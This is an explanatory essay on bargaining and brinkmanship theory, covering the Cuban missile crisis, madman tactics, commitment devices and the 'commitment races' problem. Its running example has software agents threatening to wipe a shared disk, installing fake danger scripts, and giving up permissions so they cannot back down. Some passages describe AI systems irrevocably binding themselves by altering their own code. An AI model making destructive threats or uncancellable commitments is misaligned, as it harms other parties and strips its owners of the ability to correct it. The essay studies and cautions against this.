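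The rule depends on each agent knowing what the proposals and the fallback are worth to the other. The lab agent could gain by pretending that its old machine does six hours' work. The agents also face a game of Chicken when their critical risks are equal, because each would rather wait for the other to concede.

### When neither side knows the other's limit

Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study rational opponents who can't see each other's stakes. Their model is a war of attrition that may end in disaster. Two sides move up a scale of escalation, and disaster strikes at a random level that neither side knows in advance. Each side chooses the level at which it will concede. The payoffs are:

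- 0 for both sides if disaster comes first
- 1 for the side that concedes first
- 1 plus a bonus for the side that outlasts the other

A side's bonus is what winning is worth to it. Each side knows its own estimate of its bonus, while the other side knows only how likely each possible value is. On this scale, a side with bonus b has a critical risk of b/(1 + b), so a bonus of 0.5 gives a critical risk of one third.

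Imagine a side with a bonus of 0.5 considering one more small step. If the other side concedes during that step, it gains 0.5. If disaster strikes, it loses the 1 point that it could have had by conceding. It should therefore continue as long as the other side is more than twice as likely to concede during the step as disaster is to strike. In general, each side concedes at the level where:

bonus × rate at which the other side concedes = rate at which disaster strikes

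A side with a larger bonus holds out longer, so the side with the smaller bonus concedes first if disaster doesn't intervene.

If every bonus from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the rule implies that a side with bonus *b* plans to continue until its chance of having escaped disaster has fallen to (1 − *b*)*e*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *e* is about 2.718. With a bonus of 0.5, it will run a total risk of 18% if the other side never gives way. With a bonus of 0.9, it will run a total risk of 75%, which can exceed its critical risk of 47% because the critical risk applies to a single gamble and this side takes many small ones. Like Ana in the dollar auction, it considers only the next step. Most opponents would have conceded long before the risk reached 75%.

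If both sides play as well as they can, the probability that one concedes before disaster, averaged over all pairs of opponents, is 4*e* − 10, or about 87%, so about one dispute in eight still ends in disaster. If the bonuses range from 0 to 2 instead, the probability of a concession falls to about 79%. Both figures come from the paper's formula with invented stakes, and nobody has measured them in real disputes.

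Larger stakes can leave both sides worse off. In one of Sorokin and Winter's examples, the average bonus rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Both sides then hold out longer, the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 87% to 81%, and each side's average payoff drops from 1.155 to 1.120.

The two sides are more likely to avoid disaster when each has a better idea of what it stands to gain. A government may not know what a disputed strait is worth to it, and an agent may not know how much its owner gains from having 40 gigabytes rather than 32. The table compares the chances of avoiding disaster when both sides know only the average bonus and when each knows its own bonus exactly.

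| Range of bonuses | Each side knows only the average | Each side knows its own bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 80% | 87% |
| 0 to 2 | 67% | 79% |
| 0 to 10 | 29% | 53% |

A side concedes sooner if it learns it has little to gain, and later if it learns it has a lot to gain. But the contest ends as soon as either side concedes, so the earlier concessions have more effect on when it ends. Both sides' average payoffs also rise. Neither side has to reveal anything to the other, so an agent that measures its owner's needs before escalating can keep the result to itself.

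If two sides are equally well informed and only one learns a little more, disaster still becomes less likely, but by half as much as when both do. If they start out unequal, the effect can reverse. In Sorokin and Winter's example, one side knows its bonus exactly and the other knows only that its own is close to 0.5. The poorly informed side gives up so early against most opponents that disaster almost never happens, and giving it slightly more information makes disaster more likely. The results assume that the two bonuses are unrelated, so they don't cover cases where both sides are unsure of the same fact, such as how much oil lies under a contested field.

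The chance of disaster does not depend on how fast the danger grows. If each level of escalation becomes more dangerous, both sides concede at lower levels, which exactly cancels the added danger. Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, had already reached a similar result for the damage brinkmanship does. Hotlines and buffer zones may therefore do less for peace than people hope if they only slow the growth of the danger, although Sorokin and Winter accept that they may help in other ways.

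By the same reasoning, a contest with a 5% script on the server would end sooner than one with a 1% script but would be just as likely to wipe the disk. This assumes that a concession takes effect immediately. If the shop agent needs two hours to respond, the 5% script is more dangerous. A more harmful disaster also leads both sides to concede earlier, because it makes winning less valuable by comparison.

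### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers first discussed air strikes and an invasion, but on 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded the removal of the missiles. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey.

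Kennedy's blockade of Cuba was a small step that was unlikely to start a war at once. But it set off events that he couldn't fully control, and the longer Khrushchev held out, the more likely one of them was to go wrong. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, find the simplest explanation, that Kennedy threatened nuclear war and Khrushchev believed him, inadequate because the threat was too terrible for Kennedy to carry out deliberately.

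The model is a game of Chicken that the two sides play once a day for up to thirteen days. A side that concedes alone loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither concedes, disaster may strike that day, and if it doesn't, they play again the next day. Each side knows how much it would lose in a disaster, but the other side knows only that this loss is between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. A leader who would lose less than 1 in a disaster would never concede, and in the model one leader in ten on each side is that extreme.

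Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), an earlier draft of the paper with the same assumed payoffs, gives the daily figures. If neither side concedes, the chance of disaster is 1% on 16 October and 20% on the 24th, when the blockade took effect. It rises to 50% on Friday the 26th, 75% on Saturday and 100% on Sunday, when American attack plans would have gone ahead. These are guesses, but Kennedy put the chance of war at 20% on the day the blockade began. Writers also attribute to him a later estimate of between one in three and even odds.

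In the solution, the leaders with the most to lose concede early, and by Saturday only those with less than 1.8 to lose are left. Allowing for last-minute concessions, the chance of disaster that day is close to 50%. Dixit and colleagues report a chance of nearly 60% over the whole crisis.

The Saturday figure follows from the assumptions, but the total seems much too high. The crisis lasts until Saturday only if both leaders have costs below 1.8. The chance of that is 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3%, so Saturday's danger adds little to the total. Multiplying each day's risk by the chance of reaching that day and adding the results gives about 16%. The published total appears to count only the concessions made the day before.

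A 16% chance of nuclear war is still alarming, and it applies to two leaders picked at random, whereas the real ones were tougher than average. But the assumed daily dangers imply that if both sides held out through Saturday, they would have had only a 4% chance of avoiding disaster up to that point. Either the world was very lucky or the assumed dangers are too high. Dixit and colleagues describe their results as only rough indicators.

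Events that neither leader had ordered are stronger evidence that the danger was real:

- A Soviet submarine crew considered firing a nuclear torpedo after a confrontation with the American navy. In one account, an officer named Vasili Arkhipov refused his consent. In another, he was still outside the submarine to see an American apology only because a signalman ahead of him had got stuck in the hatchway with his searchlight.
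- A local Soviet commander interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow had intended, and a missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba.
- Another American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace.
- The American general Curtis LeMay, without Kennedy's knowledge, sent nuclear bombers past their usual turning points to where Soviet radar would detect them.

As a junior adviser during the crisis, Ellsberg thought the chance of war was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He assumed that Khrushchev had to back down because the Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons. He later decided that the much higher estimates of senior officials had been right. He hadn't known how much control they were losing.

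It is less clear how much the danger contributed to the settlement. The Soviet leadership had decided on 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, not to let the crisis lead to war. By the 25th it was willing to withdraw the missiles in exchange for an American promise not to invade Cuba, but it kept looking for a better deal. The Americans knew none of this. The two sides might therefore have been able to settle before the most dangerous days, and the Soviet side's main gain from those days was the removal of obsolete American missiles from Turkey.

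Dixit and colleagues add that brinkmanship works only if the danger stops when the other side complies. LeMay still wanted to attack after Khrushchev had backed down. If the Soviet leaders thought Kennedy couldn't restrain men like him, they had little to gain by giving in. Likewise, the laboratory's script has to stop as soon as the file shows an even split, and the shop agent has to be able to tell beforehand that it will.

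### Can the danger be harmless?

A threat of shared disaster works against a well-informed opponent only if the danger is real. If the shop agent knows that the disk is safe, it has no reason to give way. The lab agent could install a fake script, and this might work against an opponent that can't check, but an agent with administrator rights can read the script. Over enough disputes, a real danger will sometimes end in disaster, even if nobody is angry or careless.

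The benefit can also be small. If both sides have the same bonus and know it, Sorokin and Winter's formula puts the chance of avoiding disaster at 2 ÷ (2 + bonus). The server's payoffs correspond to a bonus of two thirds, which makes the chance 75%. When disaster is avoided, the winner gets 5 and the loser 1, an average of 3. In the other 25% of contests, the disk is destroyed and each side gets −5. Each side can therefore expect 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1, which is no more than it would get by giving way at once.

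Private stakes improve the average result somewhat. With bonuses from 0 to 1, each side averages 1.155, compared with 1 for always conceding at once. But if the two sides tossed a coin for the prize, each would average 1.25 with no risk of disaster.

These averages are much less encouraging than the 2.04 that the laboratory could expect from its small threat. In that calculation, only the laboratory creates a risk, and the shop agent either complies or fails to respond. If the shop agent can answer with a script of its own, or wait for the laboratory to back down, the threat becomes a war of attrition. But Sorokin and Winter's model doesn't let either side propose an even split, so it may understate what two agents that can talk would achieve.

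Models of this kind leave out other things that matter in real crises. The political scientist Powell points out that military strength plays almost no part in standard accounts of brinkmanship, largely because theorists assume it away. In his own model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. Ellsberg lost confidence in such models after American policy failed in Vietnam. Officials there had shared some of the models' unrealistic assumptions, which helps explain why they chose a policy that should have looked unpromising from the start. *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002) calls the models' relevance to other actual crises "both limited and suspect".

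## How can an agent bind itself to a threat, and what if both sides do?

The lab agent's threat to wipe the disk at noon was hard to believe because the agent could still change its mind. Brinkmanship solves this by leaving the disaster partly to chance. The agent can also give up its ability to back down, like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver watches.

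Suppose the lab agent sets its analysis to claim 40 gigabytes every time it starts, then gives up its permission to change that setting, so it can only hold. The shop agent gets −5 if it holds too and 1 if it gives way, so it gives way, and the laboratory gets 5 points a day instead of 1. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) separates lying about the facts, as when a buyer understates his income, from purely tactical moves. The lab agent's move is tactical. It requires no bluff and works even if the shop agent knows every number in the table.

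A commitment device is anything that removes or penalises an agent's own option to back down. A penalty has to be large enough to change the agent's choice. Suppose the laboratory owes a third party 4 points whenever its agent gives way. Giving way when the shop agent holds out is then worth 1 − 4 = −3, which is still better than the −5 from a collision. The shop agent can therefore hold out, and the laboratory has only lowered its own payoff from giving way. The penalty has to exceed 6 points before the lab agent would rather collide.

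Even a perfect commitment device can't deter the other side if they don't know about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet machine that retaliates automatically fails to deter an attack because the Soviet leaders haven't announced it yet. The shop agent also has to understand the commitment, and it may not if all it sees is a changed line in a settings file. It has to believe that the lab agent can't undo the change, which is doubtful if the lab agent still has administrator rights. The shop agent must also be unable to undo the change itself, because otherwise it will. Finally, the lab agent has to commit first. If the shop agent has already bound itself to hold, a second commitment guarantees a collision. If these problems together put the chance of a collision above the laboratory's critical risk of 40%, the laboratory does better to keep its 1 point a day.

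### Pledges, delegates and machines

Politicians bind themselves by making promises in public. A leader who then retreats suffers what political scientists call an audience cost, such as a lower chance of re-election. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) gives an example from India, where the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands over an anti-corruption bill. At first nobody could tell which of them the public would support. Hazare then attracted so many supporters that he would have lost a great deal of credibility by retreating. The government had less to lose and backed down.

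Vague threats seem to bind less than explicit ones. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites survey experiments by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf in which Americans punished leaders for failing to carry out explicit nuclear threats but not ambiguous ones. A software agent has an audience that could punish it only if somebody keeps a record of its promises, so a deposit it forfeits by backing down may bind it better than a pledge.

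An agent can also hand the decision to someone with less reason to back down. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) describes a bargaining experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which people gained by sending a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances. But a human delegate can still refuse to act.

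Automating a response leaves fewer chances for someone to refuse to carry out the threat. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had also lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, who would decide whether to launch.

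Software agents can also publish their source code. If the lab agent's program contains no instruction for giving way, the shop agent can see that for itself. The shop agent still needs proof that the published program is the one running and that the laboratory's owner won't replace it. For an agent built on a large AI model, the readable part may be little more than written instructions, which influence what the agent does but don't guarantee it. Owners should also hesitate to allow a commitment they can't cancel, because they couldn't correct a mistake in it.

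### Does it help to seem mad?

A reputation for stubbornness can replace a device. In several of the models Dutta surveys, some bargainers are obstinate and never lower their demands. A rational bargainer can then gain by imitating them, because the other side can't be sure which kind it faces. But both sides can do this, and in one of these models, by Abreu and Gul, agreement may then come late. On the server, two agents that both pretend to be obstinate would again be in a war of attrition.

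The madman theory applies the same idea to irrationality. A leader tries to look unstable so that others will believe a threat of mutual ruin. Richard Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his memoirs that Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think his hatred of communism might drive him to use nuclear weapons. In October 1969 Nixon's administration secretly put American forces on worldwide alert, and eighteen B-52 bombers flew patterns near the Soviet border for three days. The war in Vietnam continued for years. The historian Jeremi Suri and the political scientist Scott Sagan think the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, didn't understand the signal. The purpose of the alert is also disputed, since Nixon may have meant it to deter a Soviet attack on China.

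The political scientists Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge conclude that madman tactics usually fail, for three reasons. The other side may miss the message, may not believe it, or may believe it but have little reason to concede, because it can't trust a madman to stop once it complies. Nixon tried to suggest that he had been pushed too far and would calm down if he got his way. A leader who threatens everyone all the time can't offer that assurance.

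Roseanne McManus, who also studies international crises, finds that some kinds of perceived madness help in bargaining and others hurt. She adds that a leader who openly claims to be using the madman theory undermines it. The evidence is hard to interpret because there are few cases and leaders may try the strategy only in disputes they were likely to lose anyway. Still, it gives an agent little reason to act erratically on purpose, especially if the other agent can read its code.

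### An experiment on automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a threat is more convincing when a machine would carry it out. British participants read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. In one version, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces or send strike aircraft against them, but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In the other, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO does either. Some participants read that Putin would give the order, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically when it detected NATO's missiles or aircraft.

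The first study, in September 2023, recruited 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56% thought so, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Participants put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin would carry it out himself. Strong opposition to crossing the line was also higher, at 20% compared with 10.9%.

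The wording may have exaggerated this difference, because participants who read about the automated threat were told in one sentence that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second study, with about 1,060 participants, left that sentence out. The automated threat was still more credible, but its advantage in making people back down was no longer statistically significant.

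The third study, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament, who each read both explicit threats. The table shows their average answers.

| | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Unwillingness to cross it, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
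| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, even though automation made no significant difference to how likely they thought a nuclear attack was. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. The study didn't test either explanation.

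So automation seems to make a threat somewhat more persuasive, but the effect is smaller and less consistent among people closer to the real decision. The scenario also favors the threatener. Only Russia could bind itself, and participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, which an opponent in a real crisis might doubt.

Explicit threats also had drawbacks. They made the public see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. In the first study, automation raised the estimated chance of an accidental launch by about 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings are not an argument for building such systems.

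### When both sides try

Suppose the shop and the laboratory already split the memory evenly, for 3 points each. Each can try to bind itself to hold, without knowing whether the other is trying too. Each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. If neither side is bound, both give way and keep the even split. If only one is bound, it gets 5 points and the other gives way and gets 1. If both are bound, they collide and get −5 each.

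Against a rival that tries, the average payoffs are:

- trying: −5*s*² + 5*s*(1 − *s*) + 1(1 − *s*)*s* + 3(1 − *s*)²
- abstaining: 1*s* + 3(1 − *s*)

| Chance that a try succeeds | Rival tries: try | Rival tries: abstain | Rival abstains: try | Rival abstains: abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.68 | 2.60 | 3.40 | 3.00 |
| 0.8 | −2.12 | 1.40 | 4.60 | 3.00 |

With an unreliable device (*s* = 0.2), each side does better by trying to commit, whatever its rival does. Both therefore try, and they collide 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Each averages 2.68, less than the 3 it would get if the device didn't exist, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

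With a reliable device (*s* = 0.8), a side does better to try to commit only if it expects its rival to abstain. This is the game of Chicken again, one step earlier, and the two sides still need some outside fact to settle which of them commits. If both try because neither expects the other to, they collide 64% of the time.

The threshold is *s* = 0.25, the same 25% that balanced the original game, because a side deciding whether to hold only needs to know how likely its rival is to hold. As in that game, a worse collision lowers the threshold.

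*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) was the first to model this problem formally. In Dutta's description of the model, two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each privately learns how much it would lose by retreating, then decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. Each makes an aggressive demand, hoping that retreating will turn out to be too costly for itself but not for the other. Rational bargainers can therefore fail to agree. When a high cost of retreating is unlikely, every equilibrium includes some risk of failure, much as at *s* = 0.2 on the server.

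In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, a commitment device holds a bargainer to its demand with a fixed probability *s* and otherwise releases it, so the bargainer doesn't choose whether to stick to its demand. If devices can fail and using one slightly lowers the bargainer's payoff, both sides demand everything, and there is a conflict when both are held to their demands, which happens with probability *s*². If devices never fail, possible outcomes include one side committing and taking everything, and a high risk of conflict.

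At *s* = 0.8, Ellingsen and Miettinen expect both sides to try and to collide 64% of the time, while on the server a side that expects its rival to try would abstain. The models differ in how much worse a collision is than giving way. In theirs, a bargainer who gives way to a demand for everything gets nothing, the same as in a collision, so it loses little by trying. If a collision on the server also brought the same as giving way, 1 point, trying would be worth 1.72 against a rival that tries and abstaining would still be worth 1.40, so a side would try there too. Reckless commitments are therefore more tempting when a breakdown is hardly worse than giving way.

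Dutta finds that a greedy demand can trap the opponent by making retreat worse than a collision. This is a reason for moderation that is missing when the chance of being stuck doesn't depend on the demand. Suppose the shop agent loses 7 points if it breaks its pledge, and a collision is worth −5 to it. If the lab agent holds out for its full 40 gigabytes, giving way is worth 1 − 7 = −6 to the shop agent, so it would rather collide. If the lab agent asks only for an even split, giving way is worth 3 − 7 = −4, so the shop agent can accept. In Dutta's model, the talks never fail when both sides face the same penalty for retreating, that penalty can take any value in a range, and both sides learn it almost exactly after making their demands.

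People may also be less greedy than the models assume. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One person made a single offer, and if the other refused it, the first got 2 euros and the second got nothing. In one version, the second person could first make a binding commitment to refuse anything below a chosen amount. A selfish player should demand 10 euros, but most demanded about half. When both could commit at the same time, they stayed even closer to an even split. In the later rounds, pairs in both versions shared out nearly all the money, while pairs who couldn't commit still wasted a significant part of it. The result is encouraging, but half of 12 euros is an obvious target, and a shop and a laboratory may not have an equally obvious way to split what they're bargaining over.

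With more than two parties, the voting rule matters. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, another theoretical study, finds that under unanimity there is always an equilibrium in which some of the gains are lost, while under any majority rule every equilibrium is efficient. This is probably because a majority can leave out a member who has committed to demanding too much, whereas under unanimity that member can block any agreement.

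### The race to commit first

If the first side to commit wins, each side has a reason to commit as early as it can. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could be disastrous for advanced AI systems. The argument concerns agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to a credible threat itself unless a reputation for giving in would harm it more later.

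The race to commit first depends on which commitments an agent knows about when it makes its own, and this need not match the order in which the agents commit. An agent may work out what another agent will do by studying its code or reasoning about it, long before they meet. If it keeps thinking, it may discover that its rival has already committed, and then its best choice is to submit. It can avoid this by committing before it finds out, but then it makes a permanent decision when it knows least about the game, its rival and the possible consequences.

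Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents would weigh the benefits of waiting to think further, but that the race would still push them to commit sooner than is good for them collectively. Even if people rarely make ruinous threats or carry them out, the same may not hold for programs, which might bind themselves for life by altering their own code. People can't easily do that. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and who was lucky that she couldn't make the commitment binding.

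A third objection is that an agent foolish enough to rush into this would also fall for other bad arguments for acting at once, and so would be too incompetent to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it. He also doesn't think disaster is the default outcome, and says he isn't certain the problem is a big one. The argument rests on reasoning about idealised agents, and the sources behind it include no experiment showing capable agents racing in this way.

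One remedy is to make commitments conditional. The lab agent could publish a rule that it will split the memory if the shop agent's published rule also splits it, and hold otherwise. The shop then gets 3 by matching the rule and −5 by holding, so it has a good reason to match. A waiting period could also help. Each agent would announce its commitment and see what the others had announced before deciding whether to make its own binding. But an agent could refuse to take part, or bind itself secretly beforehand, so everyone would have to adopt the waiting period before any agent began making commitments.

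### Refusing to reward threats

An agent can also commit to never giving in to threats. If the lab agent knows that the shop agent has done this, it has nothing to gain from threatening. The refusal needn't be certain to deter a threat. If the lab agent has a critical risk of 40% and would have to carry out a failed threat, it gains by threatening only if the shop agent is more than 60% likely to give in. But the lab agent has to know about the policy before it binds itself to a threat. If it has already done so, the shop agent's refusal causes the breakdown it was meant to prevent.

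The policy also needs a definition of a threat. Wiping the disk is a clear case, because the laboratory would do it only to influence the shop. But suppose the shop would gain 2 points by running a backup at noon, and the laboratory would lose 20. If the shop asks for 3 points to wait until night, most of that is compensation for the 2 points it gives up. If it asks for 18, most of the demand rests on its power to harm the laboratory. An agent that refuses every such offer will miss good trades, but if it accepts them all, it encourages others to find new ways of harming it.

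Two agents that both refuse to reward threats can still end up in conflict if they disagree about which demands count as threats. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit to punishing bullies and meet years later. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Both are standard mathematical definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

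For example, suppose the shop and the laboratory are dividing ten hours of server time, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Each hour is worth 1 point, but the shop can use at most six.

- The Nash solution gives each side 5 hours, since 5 × 5 is the largest product available.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the shop 3.75 hours and the laboratory 6.25. Each side then gets 62.5% of its maximum, which is 6 for the shop and 10 for the laboratory.

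If the shop agent insists on 5 hours and the lab agent on 6.25, their demands total 11.25 hours, but only 10 are available. Each believes it is asking only for its fair share and that the other is a bully. If both have bound themselves to punish bullies, they will fight over the 1.25-hour shortfall and neither can stop.

The shop agent loses less if it sometimes accepts a low offer instead of always refusing. Suppose the lab agent offers the shop 3.75 hours and keeps 6.25, and the shop agent accepts with a probability just under 80%. The lab then averages slightly less than 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 hours, so it gains nothing by offering less than the shop considers fair. The two still reach a deal about four times in five. For this to work, the shop agent has to know what each hour is worth to the lab, and the lab agent has to believe that the refusals are random and that asking again won't change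 the answer.

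## Can a breakdown clear the way for a better arrangement?

An agent may also cause a breakdown without making any demand, hoping that a better pattern will form afterwards. But the students who briefly had free effort, and then slid back to the lowest level, show that a fresh start may change nothing. Game theorists and labour economists have looked for the conditions under which an interruption leads to a better arrangement, despite the losses it causes.

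### One bad day that corrects a mistake

In the backup example, one clock error leaves two tit-for-tat agents taking turns to offend. Agents that instead follow a rule called win-stay, lose-shift recover in two days. Under this rule, an agent repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and switches after scoring 1 or 0.

| Day | Shop's backup | Lab's backup | Shop's points | Lab's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
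| 1 | Night | Night | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Daytime (clock error) | Night | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Daytime | Daytime | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Night | Night | 3 | 3 |

On day 3 the shop agent repeats the move that earned it 5 points, while the lab agent drops the move that earned it 0. Both then get a poor result, so both switch. Overall, the error lowers the lab's total by 5 points and leaves the shop's unchanged.

Under this rule an agent changes course only when its own result is poor, so both agents will change only after a day that is bad for both. If the lab agent had overlooked the offence and waited for night on day 3, the shop agent would have earned 5 again and carried on.

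In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) simulated populations in which strategies competed and mutated, and the more successful ones spread. Win-stay, lose-shift, which they called Pavlov, did better than they had expected.

The rule does badly against an agent that always runs its backup in the daytime. The lab agent waits for night and gets 0, switches to daytime and gets 1, finds that unsatisfactory too, and goes back to waiting. It averages 0.5 points a day, though it could get 1 by giving up on cooperation. The shop agent alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. If two daytime backups brought each side 0.5 instead of 1, the shop agent's average would drop to 2.75, and it would do better by cooperating.

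Win-stay, lose-shift can also stop a laboratory from always giving way in Chicken, provided both agents treat 3 or more as a success and 1 or less as a failure. The lab agent counts its 1 point as a failure, so it switches to holding. The shop agent got 5 by holding the day before, so it holds again, and both get −5. Both then switch to giving way, get 3 each and keep giving way. If the shop agent grabbed the memory again, it would get 5 one day and −5 the next, for a total of 0, compared with 6 for two days of even splits.

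This works only if the shop agent also follows the rule. If the shop agent always holds, the lab agent alternates between 1 and −5, averaging −2, and would have done better to keep giving way. The lab agent can limit its losses by deciding beforehand how many times to try. Each failed attempt leaves it 6 points worse off than giving way would have, so stopping after two limits the loss to 12.

### A short penalty that both sides help to carry out

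Agents can also agree on a penalty in advance instead of relying on whatever harm the game already contains. In the 1980s the economist Dilip Abreu studied this for firms that collude to keep prices high. If one firm cheats, all the firms, including the cheater, briefly flood the market and earn very little or lose money, then return to the high price. Economists call this a stick-and-carrot punishment.

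On the server, the stick could be a day on which both agents take their programs offline, for −4 points each. An agent that stays online while the other is offline gets 0. The rule is:

- Both wait for night with their backups as long as both have followed the rule.
- If either agent breaks the rule, both go offline the next day.
- If both went offline as required, they return to waiting for night. If either stayed online, they repeat the penalty day.

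An agent that runs a daytime backup gains 2 points today (5 instead of 3) and loses 7 tomorrow (−4 instead of 3). An agent that skips the penalty gains 4 today (0 instead of −4) and also loses 7 tomorrow. Neither choice is worthwhile for an agent that cares about tomorrow almost as much as today.

The agents accept a payoff of −4 on a penalty day because a payoff of 3 comes next. If the penalty days went on forever, an agent that skipped one would gain 4 and lose nothing, since another penalty day would follow anyway. Neither agent would then go offline, so the penalty would not deter anyone.

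How harsh the penalty can be depends on how much the future is worth. Let *d* be the weight an agent gives to tomorrow's points compared with today's, and let the penalty day bring −*s*. An agent gains *s* by skipping the penalty, and tomorrow it gets −*s* instead of 3. It therefore goes offline only if:

*s* ≤ *d*(3 + *s*), which means *s* ≤ 3*d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *d* at 0.9, the agents will carry out any penalty up to 27 points. If the contract has an even chance of ending each night, *d* is at most 0.5 and the limit falls to 3 points. On the last day of a fixed contract, the agents won't carry out any penalty, because no later benefit can follow it.

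When mistakes are rare, a penalty of this kind lowers scores only slightly. If a clock error happens once in a hundred days, each side loses about 0.07 points a day to the penalty days, whereas two tit-for-tat agents lose 0.75 a day in the long run. But the same structure can protect a bad pattern, as it does for the prisoners with the dials, who endure one round at 100 degrees after each offence and then return to 99.

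### Why not skip the penalty?

Once the shop agent has offended, both agents face a day at −4 that can't undo the offence. Either could propose forgetting the matter and returning at once to 3 points each, and the other would gain 7 by agreeing. If the shop agent expects this, the penalty no longer deters it. Game theorists call this the renegotiation objection, and Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, among others, worked it out in the late 1980s. The objection is particularly serious for a shared breakdown, because both sides want to avoid the breakdown.

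One solution is to make the offender compensate the victim. On the day after its offence, the shop agent waits for night while the lab agent runs its backup in the daytime, so the laboratory gets 5 points and the shop gets 0. The lab agent has no reason to cancel the penalty, because returning to cooperation immediately would earn it only 3. The offence leaves the shop agent worse off, because it earns 5 points over the two days instead of the 6 it would have earned by cooperating.

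The shop agent also has a reason to accept this treatment. If it ran a daytime backup, it would earn 1 point that day instead of 0, but it would then have to make amends the next day and earn 0 instead of 3. Together, the two sides still earn 5 points on the day of the penalty, whereas they lose 8 on a day when both go offline.

Having the offender compensate the victim is therefore better than a shared breakdown when the agents can tell who offended. A shared breakdown is useful when they can't, for instance when the server slowed down and the logs don't show whose program was responsible. The agents could prevent renegotiation by having the server impose the breakdown automatically, but then they would also suffer it after every clock error.

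### Giving something up first

Sometimes the only difficulty is that each side wants a different settlement. Ana and Ben want to spend the evening together, but Ana prefers a concert and Ben a football match. They have to choose without talking. Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes. The table lists Ana's payoff first.

| | Ben goes to the concert | Ben goes to the match |
|---|---|---|
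| **Ana goes to the concert** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana goes to the match** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Now let Ana burn a banknote worth 1 point in front of Ben before they choose. This lowers all her payoffs by 1, so it looks pointless. Eric van Damme in 1989, and Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel in 1992, explained how it could nevertheless get Ana her way:

1. If Ana burns the note and then goes to the match, she ends up with 0 at most. Without burning it, she could expect at least 0.75 by going wherever she thought she had the better prospects. Burning the note makes sense only if she is going to the concert.
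2. Ben works this out and goes to the concert too, because 1 is better than 0. Ana can therefore get 3 − 1 = 2 by burning the note.
3. If Ana doesn't burn the note, Ben can reason that she has turned down a sure 2 points. The match would bring her at most 1, so she must still be going to the concert, and he joins her there.

Ana ends up with 3 points without burning anything. It is enough that she could have.

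The advantage disappears if Ben has a banknote as well. Suppose they decide at the same moment whether to burn. If only one burns, both go to the event that person prefers, and the burner gets 2 while the other gets 1. If neither burns, or both do, the burning doesn't help them choose the same event. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each then chooses an event at random, and they often end up at different ones. They average 0.75 each if neither burned a note, and −0.25 each if both did.

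Each person wants to be the only one to burn their note, much as each driver in Chicken wants to be the only one who doesn't swerve. They are in equilibrium when each burns half the time. Both people then burn their notes on a quarter of evenings, and each averages 0.875 points, less than the 1 point either would get by letting the other choose.

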